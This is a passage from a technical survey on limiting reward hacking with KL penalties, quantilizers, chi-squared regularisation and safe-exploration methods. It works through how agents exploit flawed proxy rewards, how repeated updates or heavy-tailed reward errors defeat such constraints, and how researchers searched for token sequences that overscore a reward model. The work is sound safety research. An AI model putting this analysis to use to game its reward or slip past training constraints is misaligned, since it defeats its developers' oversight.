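Carey examines another assumption, that the proxy reward leaves out only harms. He writes true utility as the proxy reward plus a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and lowers the demonstrators' utility by k on average, it lowers the quantilizer's by at most k/f on average. If the hidden part can also be positive, large benefits can offset large harms in the average. Suppose half of the demonstrators' actions have a hidden value of +1,000 and the other half −1,000. The average is zero, but a quantilizer with f = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half if the proxy reward ranks it higher. Carey proves that if the hidden part has no limit in either direction,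 the quantilizer has no guarantee, while pure imitation still has one because it keeps the harms and benefits in their original proportions. If the hidden part has a lower limit but no upper one, the quantilizer has a guarantee, but imitation or plain optimisation of the proxy has a better one.

He also ran experiments on three control tasks with flawed rewards. In one, the proxy reward for a simulated one-legged robot was how far it leaned forward, while the true aim was to travel far and stay up. In all three tasks, a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy scored well on it but badly on the true measure, and the quantilizers did better than that agent. The quantilizer with f = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, a car in a valley and a pinball game. The theoretical guarantee applied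 only to the pinball task. The quantilizers were also neural networks trained on the best-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated the definition, and the cap of 1/f did not strictly apply.

Quantilizers have trouble with sequences of decisions. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One difficulty is that an agent that quantilizes ten successive decisions separately, with f = 0.1 each time, can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to 10¹⁰ times more likely than it is under the trusted policy. To limit the increase to a factor of ten over the whole episode, the agent must rank and sample whole policies. Carey's formal treatment of multi-step tasks assumes this approach, which is much harder than ranking single actions.

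### A similar cap from the KL penalty

A KL penalty can also limit the largest ratio, under some conditions. By the formula for the best policy under a penalty, each action's probability grows by the factor

π*(x) / τ(x) = exp(r(x)/λ) / Z.

If the agent makes a single decision and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most exp(1/λ). Z is at least 1, because it is the average of exp(r(x)/λ) under the trusted policy and exp(r(x)/λ) is never below 1. The ratio is therefore at most exp(1/λ), so no outcome can become more than exp(1/λ) times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. At λ = 0.1 this cap is e¹⁰, the same as for the quantilizer with f = e⁻¹⁰, and the probability of a one-in-a-billion outcome again stays below about 2 in 100,000.

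If all the rewards lie in a narrower range, the cap is tighter. In the customer-service example, rewards run from 0.5 to 1, so at λ = 0.1 the cap is e⁵, or about 148. The hack actually grew by a factor of about 125, from 0.01% to 1.3%.

A penalty and a budget of 10 nats lead to policies of the same form, but only the penalty gives this cap, because the budget leaves λ free. Suppose a one-in-a-billion outcome has reward 1 and everything else has reward 0. An agent with a 10-nat budget can raise that outcome's probability to 52% by acting as if λ were about 0.048. At that λ, exp(1/λ) is over a billion, so the cap no longer limits the probability of an outcome this rare.

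The penalty's cap also depends on an upper limit to the reward. If an exploit could score 2 instead of 1, the cap at λ = 0.1 would rise from e¹⁰ to e²⁰, or about 485 million. The cap rises in the same way when rewards add up over an episode, because it then depends on the range of the total. Even with a total between 0 and 1, chance events can weaken the cap. After an unlucky observation lowers the reward it can expect, the agent can shift its policy towards high rewards again, and the factors from successive shifts multiply. The cap describes the optimal policy π*, and imperfect training may produce a policy that exceeds it for some outcomes.

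Limits on average divergence and on the largest probability ratio are two ends of a range. Chi-squared divergence, for example, lies between them. It averages the ratio instead of its logarithm, so it penalises a rise in probability from one in a billion to one in two far more heavily than KL does.

### Limiting total variation distance

Cohen and colleagues argue that limiting total variation distance would be much worse than limiting KL divergence, even though a total variation limit of c ensures that no outcome gains more than c in probability. In support, they prove a theorem about the policy with the highest expected proxy reward among those within total variation distance c of the reference. If this policy gives an action more probability than the reference does, then that action is optimal for the proxy reward, according to the agent's own predictions. The theorem holds even if the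 reference is the trusted policy itself.

The proof is by exchange. Suppose the best policy within the limit made a suboptimal action more likely than it is under the reference. It would then also have made at least one complete future beginning with that action more likely. We can move a little probability from this future to one that begins with a better action and continues optimally. Removing the probability brings the agent closer to the reference, because the first future was more likely than under the reference. Adding it to the second future moves the agent away by no more than the same amount. The new policy is still within the limit and earns more reward, so the original policy was not the best.

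The exchange fails under a KL constraint because the two changes no longer cancel. When an action is already far above its reference probability, each further increase uses more of the budget than the last, and at some point it is better to raise a second-best action a little. In the customer-service example, under a total variation limit of 0.05, the agent moves 5 percentage points from the standard reply to the hack and leaves the tailored reply at 10%. The resulting policy has a KL divergence of 0.26 nats from the reference. The best policy with that KL budget uses the hack about 3% of the time and raises the tailored reply to 26%.

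Cohen and colleagues are concerned with cases in which behaviour that is optimal for the proxy reward is harmful. The theorem implies that, in those cases, every increase in probability that a total variation limit permits goes to harmful behaviour. They say they prefer KL because a finite KL limit prevents the agent from doing anything the trusted policy would never do, whereas a total variation limit of 0.05 allows it to do such a thing 5% of the time.

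KL's advantage is less obvious for outcomes that are rare but possible. A total variation limit of 0.05 holds a one-in-a-billion outcome to 5%, slightly better than the 5.9% that a KL limit of 1 nat allows. The two measures differ more when the limit is strict. Keeping such an outcome below one in a million requires a total variation limit of about one in a million, which lets the agent shift a choice the clerks make half the time by only 0.0001 percentage points. A KL limit of 6 millionths of a nat gives the same protection but allows a shift of about 0.17 percentage points. That leaves about 1,700 times more room for ordinary improvement, though still very little.

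## Limiting harmful exploration during learning

The bounds on rare outcomes apply to one policy at a time, but an agent that learns by trial and error acts under many policies during training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a product, which could damage itself, the factory or people nearby. If the arm can learn only from experience that a fast swing breaks things, it has to break something to learn this, and a proof that its final policy is safe does not prevent that earlier damage.

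*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in any computable environment will be "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1. Such an agent can never stop exploring, because an action it has not tried enough might still be the best. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake.

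Developers often avoid harmful exploration by training agents in simulation, where, as *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) notes, safety concerns are minimal. For an agent that must learn in the real world, a trusted policy can limit harmful exploration instead. If the agent starts as a copy of the trusted policy and always stays within a finite KL divergence of it, the agent never takes actions to which the trusted policy gives zero probability, so it doesn't need an accident to learn to avoid them.

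### The previous policy, the data and the trusted policy

Researchers use KL divergence to keep an agent close to three different policies, and the formulas look much alike.

Trust-region methods keep each new policy close to the previous one. The agent gathers experience with its current policy, estimates which changes would raise the reward, and makes a small change. Its estimates describe the situations that the current policy leads to, so they become unreliable if the policy changes a lot at once. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists REPS, TRPO and PPO as examples and gives their purpose as stable improvement.

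Offline learning trains the agent on a fixed dataset and often keeps it close to the policy that collected the data. The agent takes no actions while it learns, so it cannot do harm by exploring, but the data may contain harmful behaviour. In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) consider records of human drivers who reach their destination with varying degrees of safety. They prove that a policy's reward falls below the drivers' by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the largest KL(drivers‖policy) in any state. This bound covers only reward, so a policy that copied the drivers perfectly would satisfy it and still run red lights as often as they do. For safety, the method learns from a separate set of bad examples to estimate how undesirable each action is.

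Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the agent close to a fixed policy that people trust to avoid the harm. The guarantees about rare and impossible outcomes require this kind of closeness.

One training program can combine several of these. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the company DeepSeek trained language models to reason, uses an objective with two restraints. One removes the incentive to move an action's probability too far from its value under the policy that generated the latest replies. The other is a KL penalty towards a separate reference policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also measures the divergence between the current policy and the slightly older one that generated the training replies, and ignores some low-scoring replies when that divergence is large, again for stability. So a model trained "with a KL constraint" was not necessarily kept close to a trusted policy.

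### How small steps add up

Suppose a trust-region method limits each update to a divergence of 0.01 nats from the previous policy, and the original policy takes a harmful action one time in a billion. If every update raises that action's probability as much as the limit allows, the probability reaches about 0.08% after one update, 0.7% after two and 2% after three. It passes 50% at the thirteenth update, and within 24 updates the agent can take the action every time.

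The KL divergences between successive policies add up to less than 0.24 nats, but the final policy always takes an action to which the original gave a probability of one in a billion, so it is ln 10⁹ ≈ 20.7 nats from the original. KL divergences along a chain of policies do not bound the divergence between its ends. A fixed budget of 0.24 nats from the original policy would have capped the action's probability at about 1.5%. In practice, an agent would rarely try a one-in-a-billion action and so would not learn that it is rewarded, but a few thousand trials would probably include an action with a probability of one in a thousand.

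The same thing happens with a KL penalty if the reference policy moves. For a single decision, training to the optimum multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(r/λ) and rescales them. If the result then becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies by exp(r/λ) again. After n rounds the total factor is exp(n·r/λ), as if the designers had used a penalty of λ/n towards the original reference. The customer-service example with λ = 0.2 gives:

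| Rounds of training at λ = 0.2 | Equivalent λ with a fixed reference | Probability of the hack | KL from the original reference, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.3% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 57% | 4.77 |
| 8 | 0.025 | over 99.9% | 9.21 |

In training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps over 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds. The penalty coefficient was 0.001, so if each round had reached its optimum, the effective coefficient against the original model would have been about 0.00004. The true figure was probably higher, since 400 steps are unlikely to reach the optimum. DeepSeek wanted the model to find ways of reasoning that human examples might not contain, and was not relying on the original model as a safeguard. It used fixed rules to check the answers because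 a learned reward model would have been open to reward hacking.

### Every policy that acts

KL regularisation provides protection during learning only if KL(π‖τ) stays within the budget for every policy π that acts in the real environment, including interim policies that training later discards. If training produces 10,000 policies and the designers check only the last, the other 9,999 have no guarantee.

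In Cohen and colleagues' theory, the policy includes how the agent learns from its history, so a cap on the policy applies to the whole learning process. In most engineering work, "policy" means the network at one point in training, so each version needs its own cap. Cohen and colleagues built the cap into the network in their experiments, so it applied to every interim version, and they raised it gradually during training.

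An ordinary KL penalty gives interim policies a weaker guarantee. An interim policy's score is its expected reward minus the penalty λ·KL(π‖β). If this score is at least as high as the reference policy's, the penalty cannot exceed the policy's gain in expected reward over the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the divergence is then at most 10 nats, which still allows an outcome with a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference to reach 52%. If a bad update pushes the score below the reference's, this limit is not guaranteed until the score recovers.

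### Repeated episodes

If an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster in each independent episode, its chance of causing at least one disaster over 10,000 episodes is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance to 1%, the risk per episode must be about one in a million. Running copies of an agent in parallel adds risk in the same way. Cohen and colleagues ran 64 conversations in parallel, which in a real environment would have meant 64 chances of an accident at once.

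A KL budget that resets every episode constrains an agent much less than the same budget for its whole lifetime. Suppose the trusted policy causes some outcome in one episode in a billion, and the agent acts for 1,000 episodes. With 0.1 nats per episode, the agent can raise the outcome's probability to about 0.7% in each episode, which gives it a 99.9% chance of causing the outcome at least once. With 0.1 nats for all 1,000 episodes together, that chance is at most about 1.2%.

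Cohen and colleagues use a lifetime KL budget in their theory, but in their experiments they use a weaker limit that gives each conversation a new budget of 10 or 20 nats.

A lifetime budget also has a disadvantage, because even a modest improvement uses some of it every time. In the customer-service example, raising the tailored reply from 10% to 23% took 0.12 nats per complaint, or 1,200 nats over 10,000 complaints. An agent that could save up a budget that large could do almost anything once. Designers who want lasting improvement would therefore also need to cap each episode, and the accumulated risk would then depend mainly on that cap.

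### Constrained Policy Optimization

Some safe exploration methods measure harm directly with a cost function, which assigns a number to each unsafe event, and require the expected total cost to stay below a limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), developed by Achiam and colleagues, searches at each update for the policy with the highest reward among those that are close to the previous policy and whose estimated cost is within the limit.

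The estimate uses states that the previous policy visited, and the KL limit on each step keeps it roughly accurate for the new one. If the step has a divergence of at most δ and later costs are discounted by a factor γ per step, the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action before the old policy takes over. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is about 1,400ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is useless once ε is above about 0.07. The guarantee also depends on a correct cost function, because staying close to the previous policy limits the error in the cost estimate but does not identify what is harmful.

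Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots, some of which earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. CPO kept costs near the limit through most of training. A comparison method that slowly adjusts the penalty on cost usually ended with a safe policy but broke the limit along the way. In one trial, costs jumped faster than the penalty could rise when a four-legged robot learned to run. With a fixed penalty, the same robot ignored the cost at a coefficient of 1 and never earned reward at a coefficient of 5. Cohen and colleagues had similar trouble with a fixed KL penalty.

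Later tests were less favourable to CPO. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) found that CPO broke the limit in all four tasks, and attributed this to errors in the approximations that make CPO practical for neural networks. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found violations in two tasks, both during training and after the policy had settled. In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), CPO needed about 1.5 million training steps to come within the limits, so many of its interim policies were unsafe. All three papers proposed rival methods, but they agree that CPO can violate its limits. More recently, *CSPO* (2026) used CPO as a baseline in experiments on how quickly an agent returns to safe behaviour after a violation.

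### Falling back on a safe policy

A trusted policy can also serve as a backup that takes control when the agent is about to exceed its cost limit. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a method called SOOPER. The backup policy comes from earlier data or a simulator, and it is safe but does not perform especially well.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the episode's cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the action and the backup then controls the rest of the episode. If the total is below the limit, the agent acts. Otherwise, the backup takes over. With a limit of 10 and a cost of 4 so far, the agent may take an action with an estimated future cost of 5 but not 7. The agent practises risky actions inside a learned model of the environment, where an episode ends when the backup would have taken over.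 The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the backup would have earned from there, so it learns to keep control when it can safely do better.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of training. They also prove that the average shortfall in reward, compared with the best safe policy, shrinks towards zero over more episodes. The proof requires a known bound on how sharply the environment can respond to a change in action, and a learned model whose error margins contain the true values. The most demanding assumption is that, from every state, the backup's expected cost is no higher than that of the best policy that respects the limit. This includes states that the backup would never have reached by itself, where people may have no evidence about how it behaves.

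SOOPER's guarantee depends on total cost, not on KL closeness to the backup policy. The agent may take actions that the backup never takes, as long as the backup can still keep the total cost down afterwards. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover unsafe actions that the cost function omits, even those the backup never takes.

SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning in five simulated tasks whose physics differed from the backup's training conditions. Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car met the safety limit during training and ended with about twice the backup's reward. The tests used neural networks to estimate uncertainty, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. The tests also measured average cost, usually from batches of 128 trajectories. An accident with a probability of 1 in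 10,000 would appear in such a batch only about 1.3% of the time. Wendl and colleagues leave open the case that Cohen and colleagues' theory describes, in which an agent learns in one continuous life without resets.

### Choosing how close to stay

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, base their guarantee on closeness to a safe policy. For each action, their method takes the lower of its probability under a newly trained policy and M times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the results to sum to one. This limits the largest ratio between an action's probability under the resulting policy and under the safe policy, much as a quantilizer does, and so also limits the KL divergence.

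The user states an acceptable rate of violations, rather than guessing a suitable M, and supplies a record of the safe policy's actions, each marked as a violation or not. The method estimates the new policy's violation rate by weighting each recorded action by how much more likely the new policy makes it. It then raises M from a cautious starting value until the estimate, plus a margin for the next, unseen action, would exceed the acceptable rate.

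Prinster and colleagues prove that the average violation rate exceeds the user's limit by at most a term that is small if no single record affects M very much. The proof assumes that the safe policy meets the limit and that the situations the agent faces do not change over time. It also uses exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments approximate them. In one experiment, a small language model proposed improvements to sequences in an artificial version of molecular design. Without the limit, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for a valid sequence. The method controlled this rate. When the limit was above 60%, the method also found slightly better sequences than the model did without it, presumably because it wasted fewer attempts.

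A limit of 60% can be acceptable for invalid sequences, which only waste an attempt, but it would be absurd for disasters. Strict limits require a lot of data. Even if the safe policy's record contains no violations, certifying a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 recorded actions because of the margin for the unseen action, and it usually takes more once the new policy differs from the safe one.

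## When errors in the reward defeat the constraint

An agent under a KL constraint diverges from the trusted policy in whatever way most increases the proxy reward, so the errors in the reward determine how much of that divergence produces real improvement. Some errors only waste part of the allowed divergence, but others let the agent get an enormous proxy reward at almost no KL divergence, and even a very strict limit does not stop the agent from exploiting them.

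### Overoptimisation curves

Overoptimisation occurs when true utility falls while the proxy reward still rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how it depends on KL divergence. True utility is expensive to measure because people have to judge the texts, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

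Let d be the square root of KL(agent‖reference). The gain in gold score closely followed two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: d · (c₁ − c₂ · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (c₁ − c₂ · ln d)

The constants c₁ and c₂ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

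Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Under best-of-n, the peak is at d = c₁/(2c₂) and the gain disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Optimising to a KL budget eight times the one at the peak would therefore produce a model worse than the original.

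Larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The size of the language model made little difference. Models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the agent achieved a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but its gold score at that divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty made the gold score settle earlier, which had the same effect as early stopping. They tested this with only one policy size and one reward model size, and warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. If the result holds more widely, a KL penalty determines where training ends on the curve of gold score against KL divergence, but does not raise that curve.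 Developers would still need to find where the gold score peaks, and the proxy reward would not show them, because it keeps rising after that point.

Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. If the noise is independent of quality and both follow normal distributions, selecting for high scores partly selects for noise, which slows the improvement in quality but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues expect the fall to come mainly from texts unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and continue to reward length when it no longer helps. Cohen and colleagues have another explanation, concerning learned reference policies.

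### How large a budget the data can support

The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

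Later work suggests that a KL budget tuned on one model may be wrong for another, despite the agreement between Gao and colleagues' two model sizes. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained three sizes of the Pythia language model with an entropy bonus and no reference policy. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at KL divergences that the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached without immediate collapse. With a KL constraint, training of the largest model remained stable and the policy diverged little from the reference.

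Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh feedback as the agent changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds c₂ · d · ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in later experiments, where retraining slowed overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each time.

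Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the budget should grow with the amount of preference data. They treat the true rewards of possible replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the designers have M comparisons between pairs of replies and a budget of b nats, the average gain over the reference is at most

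σ · √( 2 · min( b, ln(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the fraction of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from the data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies. The agent knows nothing about the others, so it cannot do better than the best relevant reply among those 2M. The budget should therefore grow in line with ln(pM), and a thousand times as much data justifies only about 7 more nats.

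In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew linearly with √(ln M), with R² (the share of the variation that the fit explains) between 0.97 and 0.99 for noise-free labels. M and √M fitted much worse, though ln M did about as well for the smallest proxy. The experiments selected or reweighted up to 8,192 sampled replies per prompt and did not train a policy, so they could miss exploits that are too rare to sample. The theory does not describe the fall after the peak, because the proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate from the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never makes the average result worse.

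### Heavy and light tails

The limit on the gain from a budget of b nats comes from a general inequality. For any quantity X and any s > 0,

E_π[X] ≤ ( KL(π‖β) + ln E_β[exp(sX)] ) / s.

If X is normal under the reference, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the best choice of s gives a bound of σ√(2b). An agent with a KL budget of 10 nats can raise the average of X by at most 4.5 standard deviations, and one with a budget of 0.08 nats can raise it by at most 0.4.

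The inequality is useless if E_β[exp(sX)] is infinite for every s > 0. This happens when X is heavy-tailed, meaning that P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, exp(sx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every s > 0. A distribution with P(X > x) = 1/x² is heavy-tailed, as are many financial returns. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine how heavy tails affect KL regularisation. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. They show in Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

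The proof constructs one by raising the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to k/t, for some constant k. All values above t become more likely by the same factor, and all values below t become less likely by another. Values above t now contribute at least t × k/t = k to the mean, so the mean rises by at least about k. Because the scaling is uniform on each side of t, the KL divergence equals the divergence between the old and new yes-or-no distributions for whether the value exceeds t.

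Take an error with P(X > t) = 1/t² and let k be 10. At t = 1,000, the construction raises a one-in-a-million event to 1%. This costs 0.01 · ln(10,000) ≈ 0.092 nats, less 0.010 nats because all lower values become slightly less likely, or about 0.08 nats in total. The proof guarantees a rise in the mean of about 10. The actual rise is about 20, because values above 1,000 average 2,000 in this distribution. With higher thresholds, the same rise becomes cheaper:

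| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t, reference | Probability of exceeding t, agent | Rise in mean reward | KL divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 20 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 20 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.020 |

The trick fails with an exponential tail, P(X > t) = e⁻ᵗ. Raising the probability of exceeding 1,000 to 1% requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats and raises the mean by about 10. Raising the probability of exceeding a million to 0.001% increases the mean by the same amount and still requires about 10 nats. A higher threshold doesn't reduce the divergence needed because the log-probability of exceeding it falls in proportion to the threshold. Theorem 2 generalises this to any light-tailed quantity. A bounded KL divergence bounds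 the quantity's mean, and the mean returns to its original value as the divergence shrinks to zero.

Theorem 3 applies the construction to language models. It assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and has a heavy tail with a finite mean under the reference policy. The construction raises the probability of every reply that scores above a threshold t by the same factor, then derives the token probabilities that produce this distribution of replies. The resulting policy has arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

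Together, Theorems 2 and 3 describe what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If utility is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies do very well on both numbers that designers monitor, with a huge proxy reward and almost no KL divergence, but are no more useful than the reference.

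If large losses of utility are light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference approaches zero cannot lose much on average. But if the losses are heavy-tailed, so that some accidents cause losses large enough to outweigh their rarity, the same construction could produce a policy very close to the reference with an arbitrarily large expected loss. The agent would have a reason to adopt that policy if the proxy reward for those accidents happened to be too high.

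When the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a KL penalty does not help, whatever its coefficient λ. The formula for the best policy divides by Z, the average of exp(r/λ) under the reference policy, and Z is infinite for every λ. There is no best policy, because another always scores higher on the penalised objective.

### When the constraint does work

Theorem 4 is the positive result. If utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility is unbounded above, then the expected utility of the best policy grows without bound as λ falls towards zero. The formal statement omits the independence assumption, which Kwa and colleagues state in the surrounding text. The printed proof also seems to assume the limit it is meant to establish.

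If the tails are lighter than every exponential, as a normal distribution's are, the best policy multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(U/λ), which equals exp(V/λ) · exp(X/λ). If V and X are also independent under the reference, the second factor cancels from the distribution of V. Utility then has the same distribution as if the agent had been trained on V without error, and lowering λ raises utility.

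The error still uses up part of the divergence. If the utility V and the error X are normal with the same standard deviation σ, a budget of b nats raises utility by σ√b, compared with σ√(2b) without the error. At 10 nats, the gain is 3.2 standard deviations instead of 4.5.

Whether the error is independent of utility matters as much as how heavy its tails are. Suppose utility is normal with standard deviation 1, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad replies, and mediocre replies, with a utility between −1 and 1, get a normal error with standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of utility. Yet an agent that selects for ever higher proxy scores will end up with mediocre replies, because large positive errors produce high scores far more often than high utility does. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting utility as 0. It should be 1, because the best mediocre replies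 need the smallest error to reach a given high score, but utility stops rising in either case.

They ran two experiments with artificial errors. In one, they drew random numbers for utility and error and applied best-of-n sampling, with n up to 65,536. When the error was normally distributed, utility kept rising with n. When the error was moderately heavy-tailed, utility usually rose at first and then began to fall between n = 100 and n = 1,000, even though the error accounted for only a fifth of the variance. Best-of-n sampling makes no reply more than n times as likely as it was under the original policy, so a cap on the largest probability ratio, such as the one a quantilizer imposes, does not prevent this failure.

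In the other experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that adapted towards a target of 0.5. They used a reward model to represent true utility and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Halfway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later, it produced a very large number of them, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the reward would have prevented this.

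### Measurements on real reward models

To find out whether existing reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues tested one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for what a reference policy writes.

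These samples contain little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the exploits in the table above that need the least KL divergence are much rarer than that. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for token sequences whose Starling scores are too high. The best one scored 2.2377, compared with a printed average of 0.3329 for Llama's ordinary output, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13.35 nats. Kwa and colleagues put the gain in expected reward at 0.0257, but their figures give 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) ≈ 0.019. The gain would be 0.0257 if Llama's average were −0.3329.

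Both gains are tiny for such a large divergence. With 13.35 nats, an agent could instead always choose from the top one in 600,000 of Llama's replies. So the search found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart in this reward model. However, it covered only a small part of the possible sequences, and a reward model that is light-tailed overall could in principle still have heavy-tailed errors.

A language model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so its reward always has a maximum. The theorems matter in practice if that maximum is very high and the scores below it look heavy-tailed. A low maximum blocks the effect. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a divergence of 0.08 nats can raise the expected reward by at most 0.2. But limiting the reward can introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that no longer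 distinguishes between a large loss and a ruinous one.

Bounded rewards also do not prevent ordinary reward hacking at moderate budgets. The rewards in the customer-service example ran only from 0.5 to 1, and the hack still reached 57%. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell too, although Kwa and colleagues found only light tails in the open reward models they tested. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility are dependent, meaning that the features that earn undeserved reward may also make the text worse. They conclude that KL regularisation alone cannot explain how well training from human feedback has worked.

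### Chi-squared regularisation

One proposed repair is to replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily:

χ²(π‖β) = E_π[ π(x)/β(x) ] − 1.

A chi-squared limit of 1 holds a one-in-a-billion outcome to about 3 in 100,000, whereas a KL limit of 1 nat allows 5.9%.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that chi-squared divergence is the right measure of how far to trust a learned reward. A reward model trained on the reference policy's replies has a small average error on those replies. Let e(x) be its error on reply x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

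E_π[|e|] = E_β[ (π/β) · |e| ] ≤ √(1 + χ²(π‖β)) · √(E_β[e²]).

Designers can estimate the last factor from data, and the factor before it shows how much larger the error can become under the new policy. If the hack in the customer-service example has a true value of 0, the reward model is off by 1 on one reply in 10,000, so the last factor is 0.01. The agent's average error is then at most 0.05 as long as χ² is at most 24.

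In the same way, a policy can raise the mean of any quantity by at most √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation under the reference. This bound covers heavy-tailed errors too, as long as their variance is finite. The 1/t² tail just misses that condition, but a tail of 1/t³ meets it. For the 1/t³ tail, raising the probability of exceeding 1,000 to 1% adds about 15 to the mean. This change has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

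With a penalty of (λ/2)·χ²(π‖β), and as long as no probability would become negative, the best policy is

π(x) = β(x) · ( 1 + (r(x) − r̄)/λ ),

where r̄ is the average reward under the reference. Probabilities now grow in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. In the customer-service example with λ = 0.02, the agent sends the tailored reply 55% of the time and uses the hack 0.25% of the time. No KL penalty raised the tailored reply above 29%. The hack overtakes the other replies only if λ falls below about 0.00008. Chi-squared regularisation works so well here because the hack is rare. It would give little protection against a fault that the reference policy commits often.

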